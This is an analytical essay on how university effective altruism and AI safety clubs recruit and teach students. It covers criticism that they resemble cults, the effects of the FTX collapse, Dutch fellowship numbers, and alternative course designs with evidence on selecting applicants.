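The Post's article is also the best available evidence about faculty, although it covers only two Stanford academics in detail. Edwards, who developed his class on human extinction with the epidemiologist Steve Luby, expected students to worry about AI-powered surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but soon found that some cared more about machines that might wipe out humanity. He thought an AI takeover was "not happening" for the next 20 or 30 years, because too many humans were involved in running the relevant systems. Luby seemed to find the arguments persuasive. He had rearranged his AI lessons to help students see the danger as imminent, and said nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be concerned.

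By mid-2023, Edwards's view had also shifted a little. He still considered climate change the bigger threat, but ChatGPT and the models that followed it had convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety. He said that interest was growing among Stanford's faculty and that a postdoctoral fellow would soon teach a computer science course on alignment. He stressed that this would be "a regular Stanford class", not one taught by students or outside experts. His complaint that the field bypassed academic review seems to have been at least as much about who checked the ideas as about the topic. Open Philanthropy had given the two men more than $1.5 million to start a research initiative on existential risk, so neither was independent of the funder.

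When Mukobi announced Stanford's AI safety club in 2022, he wrote that it would guard against "reputational hazards" by prioritizing students and avoiding "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". This was understandable, because a clumsy pitch from an undergraduate could put an expert off the subject for years. But those professors were well placed to find mistakes in the club's syllabus. Avoiding them protected the club's reputation in the short term but made Edwards's criticism more accurate.

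HenningB and Herbert (2023) reported in *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* that student groups and advocacy organizations in the Netherlands saw a shortage of academics who would offer or support AI safety projects as one of their main obstacles. Organizers aimed to have a strategy for approaching established academics by the end of March 2024. Amsterdam's group had already held a panel discussion with professors and was running weekly lunches on AI risk. Few Dutch academics may have worked on AI safety at all, so the shortage doesn't show that they had a low opinion of the groups.

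### FTX and other scandals

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 amid accusations of fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of EA's largest donors and best-known supporters. Any later fall in an EA group's popularity might therefore have been unrelated to how it recruited.

The collapse of FTX can't explain the early cult comparisons. Hawking published his essay six months before it, and Banerjee seems to have heard the Columbia rumour by early 2022. But Banerjee's essay and the Post's article both appeared when EA's reputation was already damaged. In a separate scandal in January 2023, an old email surfaced with racist remarks by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Stanford's AI safety club then stopped giving away copies of his book *Superintelligence*.

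Few students seem to have connected EA with FTX at first. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (West, 2023) summarized interviews conducted with university students between November 2022 and February 2023. Of the 233 who had come across EA, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or its founder. In May 2023, CEA asked some university organizers how worried they were about their EA group's image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, and both said they hadn't seen any effect.

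West was a senior manager at CEA, which had an interest in good news, and the interviews were a crude measure. The interviewers asked students what they thought EA meant and where they had first heard of it. A student who had learned about EA from a friend in 2021 and now distrusted it because of FTX could have answered both questions without mentioning the scandal. Another person in the movement agreed that most of the public hadn't noticed the scandal, but was almost certain that EA had lost significant credibility with "key stakeholders".

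The new co-organizer who met the hostile visitor also described a more serious problem. Another club had planned a joint event with their EA group and begun advertising it, but withdrew because its members had raised concerns about EA. The club didn't say what the concerns were, so the co-organizer could only guess whether FTX was among them.

The FTX collapse did more obvious damage inside the movement. In a survey of EA community members that December, 38% said the crisis had made them less likely to associate with EA. This could have hurt campus groups even if new students had never heard of FTX, because discouraged organizers put up fewer posters. EA also lost a major source of funding. CEA's online courses generally had fewer participants in 2023 than in 2022, even though people could take them without meeting a campus organizer. Pushy recruitment on campus is therefore unlikely to be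 the only reason EA courses shrank.

### Fewer EA fellows in the Netherlands

The clearest figures for campus EA fellowships come from the Netherlands. In February 2024, James Herbert of EA Netherlands, the movement's national organization, replied to *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?* that about 291 people had completed university groups' introductory fellowships in 2022 and about 212 in 2023, a fall of 27%. He gathered from organizers that students were far less interested in EA programmes but very interested in those on AI safety.

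The starting point makes this fall hard to interpret. EA Netherlands had been trying to seed groups at all 12 of the country's universities, according to *How to kick start 10 university groups in 6 months*. *Updates from the Dutch EA community* shows that the number of university groups rose from one to 13 in a single year. The wider totals, which include courses outside the university groups, show how unusual 2022 was:

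| People completing EA introductory courses | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University groups only | no figure | about 291 | about 212 |
| All Dutch courses | 45 | about 400 | about 300 |

The 2023 total comes from *EA Netherland's Theory of Change* (2024). New groups often recruit their founders' friends and other students who have been waiting for such a group, so a second year can be smaller even when nothing has gone wrong. And 300 is still more than six times the 2021 figure.

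Some students probably took an AI safety course instead of an EA fellowship. HenningB and Herbert reported that 162 people had completed AI safety courses with groups in Amsterdam, Delft, Groningen, Tilburg and Utrecht by November 2023, but didn't say how many had finished in 2023. If half of them had, those 81 people would slightly outnumber the 79 that the EA fellowships lost, though some students may have taken both courses.

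OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed. The collapse gave students a reason to avoid EA just as ChatGPT gave them a reason to study AI, so a comparison of 2022 with 2023 can't separate their effects. It is also unclear how far other countries followed the Dutch pattern. The person who started the thread said that university groups in Sydney had also struggled, but attributed much of this to students coming to campus less after the pandemic.

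AI safety courses were also spreading elsewhere. Around the end of 2023, BlueDot Impact estimated that over 100 local groups worldwide were using its curricula in their own courses, without much encouragement from BlueDot. Some of these groups were not university clubs, and some may have been using BlueDot's pandemics curriculum instead. Still, if EA's recruitment methods had badly damaged AI safety's reputation on campus, clubs with similar methods would have found it harder to grow.

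### Keeping a distance from EA

An AI safety club can try to avoid EA's reputation by separating from the EA group on its campus. In the 2024 poll, most organizers opposed shared social events, though a substantial minority disagreed. The poll doesn't show whether the majority also opposed sharing speakers, members or money.

People in the movement disagreed about this before the poll. One person replying to MacAskill's call for a separate AI safety movement was happy for people with no interest in EA to build AI safety groups, but didn't want EA to push out members who had come to AI safety through its principles. The commenter thought EA should acknowledge the connection and take some credit for having worried about AI early.

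Separating an AI safety club from effective altruism (EA) helps students who want to learn about AI without joining a wider movement, but it is less fair to them if the club only hides the connection. In September 2022, Mukobi emailed Stanford students about the club's seminar and warned of "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment", but he didn't mention EA or longtermism. That was a reasonable choice for an introduction to AI safety, because students can judge the case for AI risk without knowing about EA. They might still want to know that an EA-linked funder pays for the club, or that its organizers will later invite them to EA events. If they learn this from a newspaper, they may wonder what else the club left out.

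Newer clubs may have less to disclose. The Virginia AI Security Initiative at the University of Virginia advertised separate introductory fellowships in AI safety and AI policy for autumn 2026. Its homepage doesn't mention EA, but it mentions "existential risks" and the possibility that advanced AI could arrive sooner than expected. Students could therefore learn what worried the organizers before attending the first meeting, which included a free dinner.

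## Other ways to run an introductory programme

Organizers who accept some of the criticism can respond in several ways, each of which addresses a different complaint. For instance, handling objections better doesn't help a student who didn't expect a discussion course to end in careers advice. Most of what organizers have proposed or tried since 2022 fits one of four designs.

| Design | What students do | What the group counts as success | Criticism it addresses |
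|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry group | Argue about open questions and write out their own ranking of problems | Students can defend a view and state the best case against it | Facilitators pass over objections and build on disputed claims |
| Skills or research club | Learn machine learning and work on projects | Finished projects and papers | Students matter to the group only if they convert |
| Selective technical course | Read papers during the session and discuss them with an experienced facilitator | Students understand the field, and some go on to research | Facilitators repeat arguments they can't defend |
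| Short introduction, then separate career programmes | Attend a few sessions, then decide whether to apply for more | Students make an informed choice, including a choice to stop | A discussion course turns into recruitment |

### The inquiry group

In early 2023, a CEA speaker with almost seven years' experience of EA university groups described three common mistakes to organizers, using an invented character to illustrate each. Skeptical Serena asks the first, Zealous Zack, whether anyone can predict the long-run effects of an action and, if not, whether randomized trials are any use. He replies that even 20-year studies show good results, but when she presses the point, he is already talking to someone else. Overly Open Otis lets a member take up the group's time with a problem that has affected the member personally, reasoning that people in EA disagree about lots of things. Exclusionary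 Enid tells a member who wants to work on great power conflict that nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone. The member thinks such a war could make other catastrophes more likely but doesn't say so, and Enid takes his disagreement with people she considers smart as a sign that he reasons badly.

The speaker relied on anecdotes and wished for better data. But the three characters show that "be more open" is incomplete advice, because a group that copies Otis stops comparing problems.

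Banerjee's proposal avoids this by having EA groups run writing fellowships in which students work through their own cause prioritization. A student could still choose a problem for personal reasons, but would have to compare it in writing with other problems.

Hawking's recommendations were mostly about organizers' habits. He told them to stop thinking in terms of producing highly engaged members, and wanted senior people to coach and monitor organizers who produced a lot of them, not just praise them. He suggested a "red team" to criticise the plans of CEA, funders and individual groups. He also advised organizers to assume that students find them more authoritative, and harder to criticise, than they realize, and so to ask for criticism or reward it in front of other possible critics. He had no problem with offering free pizza for coming to a discussion, but he objected to rewarding students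 with respect and friendship for saying that AI safety is a big deal.

Here is how a facilitator who took this advice might handle Serena's question in an eight-week EA fellowship:

1. In week one, the facilitator restates the objection and asks Serena whether that is what she meant. They separate two claims: a trial measures effects only while it runs, and later effects could outweigh the measured ones. The facilitator accepts the first, admits to having no good answer to the second, and writes it on a list that everyone can see.
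2. Week two opens with an attempt at an answer. Unknown later effects might be good or bad, so perhaps they give no reason to prefer one charity to another. Serena replies that having no idea isn't the same as knowing that the effects cancel out. Her objection stays on the list.
3. In week five, on longtermism, the facilitator brings it back, because an argument about the far future depends on long-run predictions much more than the case for malaria nets does. The group discusses whether preventing extinction is an exception, and which later conclusions would survive if Serena is right.
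4. In the last week, each fellow writes a page naming the problem they rank first, their reasons and the strongest objection. Serena may still hold hers. The facilitator checks whether the others can state it fairly.

This might take half an hour over the whole course. The facilitator also needs to remember in week five what someone said in week one, and written notes are better used for that than for a sign-up script.

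The University of British Columbia's AI safety club tried something a little like an inquiry group. Lucy and Josh describe fortnightly round tables on topics that participants suggested, with about six to nine people at each. Participants' views varied so much that it was hard to maintain a shared understanding, and the founders recommend social events instead. An open discussion probably needs a set question and a good facilitator more than a lecture-like one does. An inquiry group's writing would also have to be compulsory. After the club's optional project failed, the founders thought they should have required it and told participants so at the start.

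An activity at their launch event worked better. An organizer read out a statement such as "I am hopeful about the development of AI", and people stood along a line from "agree" to "disagree", then talked to their neighbours. In a fellowship, a secret ballot beforehand would help, because a student alone at one end of the room may drift towards the middle.

### The skills or research club

A Columbia EA poster inviting students to scan a link to talk about AI drew applicants, but not talented machine-learning students. The person who had run the group's marketing concluded in 2022 that such students wanted to build careers, and proposed that AI safety groups imitate Machine Learning at Berkeley. That club had 50 students who each spent 15 hours a week on courses and projects. It paid nobody, including its organizers, and admitted about 7% of applicants. It attracted students with able colleagues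 and projects that often became published papers.

This design makes students' agreement less important. A student who ends up deciding that fears about AI are exaggerated has still learned to train and test models, and the club has gained a project.

An Oxford organizer worried that starting with research projects, which machine-learning students were very keen on, might attract many who mainly wanted to make AI more capable, and that the club would then spend its money training them. Oxford therefore offered research only after a round of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, so that it could select people motivated by safety.

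The proposer agreed this was a problem and suggested a technical training programme before the research. Organizers could use it to gauge how much participants cared about AI risk, and consider that when choosing researchers. The proposer also thought social atmosphere "might do most of the work" if organizers often talked about AI risk at socials and invited safety researchers to dinner.

This fix brings back much of what Hawking and Banerjee disliked. Students would have a reason to express the right concern, since research places would depend on it, and they might pick it up from the people around them rather than from the arguments. A club could instead restrict its projects to safety topics and choose people for their ability. Someone who builds a good test for deceptive behaviour in AI systems has done useful work whatever they believe about extinction. Some participants would still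 take their new skills to other kinds of AI research, but neither the proposer nor the Oxford organizer had figures on how many.

Early results from AI safety clubs are mixed. A project-heavy course at the University of Southern California attracted 30 students with strong machine-learning backgrounds in its first semester. Georgia Tech's club had more trouble, according to its *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*. About 40 people joined its self-paced training groups, and two of them still work with the club. The organizers have replaced the groups with single workshops of two or three hours. They also mentored six research projects and expect only two to produce publishable work, both behind schedule. Participants and mentors blamed a lack of time. Machine Learning at Berkeley could ask students for as much as fifteen hours a week partly because it turned away 93%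 of applicants.

A research club may also mostly serve students who need it least. A commenter from the University of Chicago's group said that giving very junior students their first research experience was among the most valuable things the group did. Yixiong and Parv, the Georgia Tech organizers, replied that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who came to them for research had no previous exposure to it.

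### The selective technical course

Several leading AI safety clubs now run a version of the third design. Harvard's AI Student Safety Team (AISST) offers an eight-week course with two-hour meetings and a free meal, led by facilitators with research experience in AI safety. AISST typically admits around half of its more than one hundred applicants each semester, according to its spring 2026 page, *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. Fellows should already know basic machine learning. The *Technical Fellowship* at Columbia's AI safety club, CAIAC, has the same prerequisites. MIT's club, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), encourages applicants with machine-learning experience but asks only for curiosity and "a willingness to engage with hard, open questions", according to its *Get Involved* page. Its autumn 2026 course began in the last week of September, with two facilitators for each group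 of about ten.

Reading during the session has become common. MIT and AI Safety UCI, the club at the University of California, Irvine, set no work outside meetings. Harvard did the same for its in-person groups in summer 2025 but asked online fellows to read for about an hour beforehand. When fellows read in the session, everyone has the text in front of them, so a sceptic can point to the sentence they doubt. However, the meeting has to be longer or the reading shorter.

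Experienced facilitators help for a similar reason. Someone who has worked on a problem is more likely to know where the evidence is weak, although they have usually decided that the problem matters.

The published topics leave some questions more open than others. AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* includes the contested questions of how far the United States should put winning against China ahead of cooperating with it on safety, and how well export controls have worked. At MIT, the topics include evidence for misalignment, the ways it could cause harm, technical approaches and careers. The list doesn't include the case that the danger is small, though some of the readings may make it. One group's choice of topics can also spread to others. BASIS, a student group at Berkeley, adapted its autumn 2025 policy syllabus from Harvard's.

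Selecting applicants could bring the original problem back. Organizers at the 2024 meeting opposed choosing talent over motivation by 9 to 3. There is little wrong with selecting for motivation if that means turning up and doing the work, but if it means already being worried about AI, selection excludes the people most likely to challenge the course.

Yale's EA group found that it couldn't predict applicants' commitment very well from interviews. Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside compared applicants' interview scores with their later engagement in four fellowships from 2019 and 2020. The rank correlations were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, where 1 would mean that the interviewers had put fellows in exactly the right order. None of the four was statistically distinguishable from zero.

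Commenters pointed out that the analysis left out everyone the group had rejected. One noted that height barely predicts pay among professional basketball players, but teams are still right to look for tall people. McCurdy and Woodside answered that in the two spring fellowships they had admitted most of the people they interviewed. The samples were also small, and even with 17 fellows, the most they ranked at once, a measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true one from about −0.4 to 0.55. The interviews weren't a strong guide, but they may have been slightly useful.

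Yale then planned to accept everyone above a baseline, if there was room. The baseline excluded applicants who said "things that seem to directly contrast with EA", since the group expected them not to be receptive. That would be sensible if an applicant were hostile and disruptive, but it could also exclude someone like Hawking's Alice.

The EA group at the London School of Economics scored applicants' open-mindedness by asking them to describe a time when evidence had changed their mind. Those with higher scores went on to engage less with the group. In the comments on *LSE EA's fellowship application scores moderately predicted*, one reader wondered whether the question instead measured a tendency to give in to social pressure. The study's author thought the small sample was the most likely explanation. But if the result were real, a group that selected applicants for future engagement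 would end up turning away open-minded people.

Off-campus programmes can select for agreement quite explicitly. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* analyses applications to its summer 2026 research fellowship. One measure scores, from 0 to 100, how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference order. A programme that pairs researchers with mentors has some reason to want shared aims, but a club that selected students this way for an introductory course would be testing them on the conclusion before teaching them the arguments.

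Harvard's first faculty-taught AI safety course, in autumn 2025, used a better admissions test. Applicants had to submit a piece of work called "Homework Zero", according to *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025). *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* describes how admitted students then replicated important papers and produced their own research. A student who doubts that AI is dangerous can do all of this well. Clubs could set beginners an easier application task, such as summarising a short article and giving the best objection to it, and grade the work anonymously.

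### A short introduction with separate career programmes

Some of the organizers who compared notes in 2024 preferred a course of three to five weeks, followed by other programmes for those who wanted to continue, because they thought a club would then waste less effort on people who will leave. At Georgia Tech in 2025–26, for example, the technical groups ended at about half their starting size, though the policy groups kept about 85% of their participants.

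Students also benefit, because those who stop after three weeks have finished the course rather than dropped out. The organizers can then say plainly that the next programme is for people considering a career in AI safety, and students can decide whether to apply. By contrast, Banerjee's fellows got their invitations to conferences and workshops from the person who had led their discussions.

Groups have adopted the open labels more readily than the shorter course. Two courses, for example, made their aims clear to applicants. Irvine describes its eight-week course as a "first step in exploring a career in technical AI safety research" and mentions catastrophic risks in the next sentence. AISST's *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, from 2025, includes the organizers' view that reducing catastrophic risks from AI is one of the most important problems of our time.

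MIT has gone furthest in separating the stages. Students who finish the fellowship must apply again to join the club. The application takes about an hour, and members get office access, computing power and meetings with researchers. The separation is incomplete, because the fellowship still lasts eight weeks and covers careers.

A short course could also be even more one-sided. If organizers cut the programme from eight weeks to three, they will be tempted to keep the arguments for worrying about AI and drop the replies. One of the three sessions should probably go to serious sceptics, so that students hear both sides before making their choice.

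### Georgia Tech's change of audience

The 2025 plan to shift Georgia Tech's recruitment towards graduate students was partly based on how long first-year students would take to train. Yixiong and Parv thought a good first-year student would need at least two years to become skilled enough for industry, and might pick up those skills elsewhere. They hoped a strong reputation would attract undergraduates without much advertising.

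A year later, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative advised that marketing "should be everywhere", especially at the start of the academic year. The club had received 359 applications for its technical and policy fellowships, 42% of them from undergraduates and 38% from graduate students. In the autumn, when places on the technical course were short, it accepted 27% of undergraduates and 50% of graduate students. In the spring, with fewer applicants, it accepted 76% and 80%. The club therefore favoured graduate students mainly when places were short, although they may have been better qualified. Over the year, undergraduates filled 41% of the places and graduate students 43%. The club gave no breakdown for the year before, so it isn't clear whether the mix changed.

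A commenter on *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* disagreed with its strategy, arguing that people with little experience have often done some of the best AI safety work and that undergraduates may be the better choice even over two years.

Graduate students are harder to push into a conclusion. They have supervisors and colleagues who can check what a facilitator tells them, and many know the technical material better than the facilitator does. The club also talked to about eight new professors, and at least six verbally committed to contributing to an AI safety research centre. That is progress towards the academic scrutiny that Edwards wanted at Stanford.

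In other respects, Georgia Tech has moved closer to the practices that critics of EA groups described. Its organizers now advise clubs to identify promising people during the fellowship and focus on them. They hold about four one-to-one conversations with newcomers a week, partly because they think people need more than blog posts and talks to change career. They are also moving the syllabus away from technical papers and towards strategy and the case for working on AI safety. By their own measure the club is doing well, with more than 15 members in paid fellowships or jobs. They report that almost all of these members had shown an interest in AI safety early on, which suggests that the club was better at finding people than at changing their minds.

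### What groups have measured

No group seems to have published a measure of whether its course improved students' reasoning or left them free to disagree. The LSE group came closest by rating how productive fellows were in discussion, as well as how engaged they became. But it was testing whether applications predicted good discussion, not whether the fellowship made anyone better at discussion. The Georgia Tech group looks for people who revise their views when the evidence changes and are aware of what they don't know. It uses these traits to decide whom to invest in, but reports attendance and placements.

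There is even less information about people who left. The lowest rank on Yale's scale of engagement was for fellows who "dropped out of the fellowship never to be seen again". The group planned to survey only people who had completed the course, a year or more after it ended.

In a 2019 survey of the wider EA movement, 27% of respondents knew of someone who had been involved in EA and then disengaged. The reasons they gave most often were a lack of interest (31%) and bad experiences with other people in EA (30%). These explanations are second-hand, and people who left may not have been frank with friends who were still involved.

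Rethink Priorities' *Help needed surveying non-EAs* describes a survey of people who came across EA and chose not to engage, or who engaged and then stopped. The research organization is running the survey because it considers the existing information "both limited and skewed". It finds respondents by asking people in the movement for referrals, which will miss many who left without making a friend. The survey also covers the whole of EA, so it can't show which fellowship put someone off.
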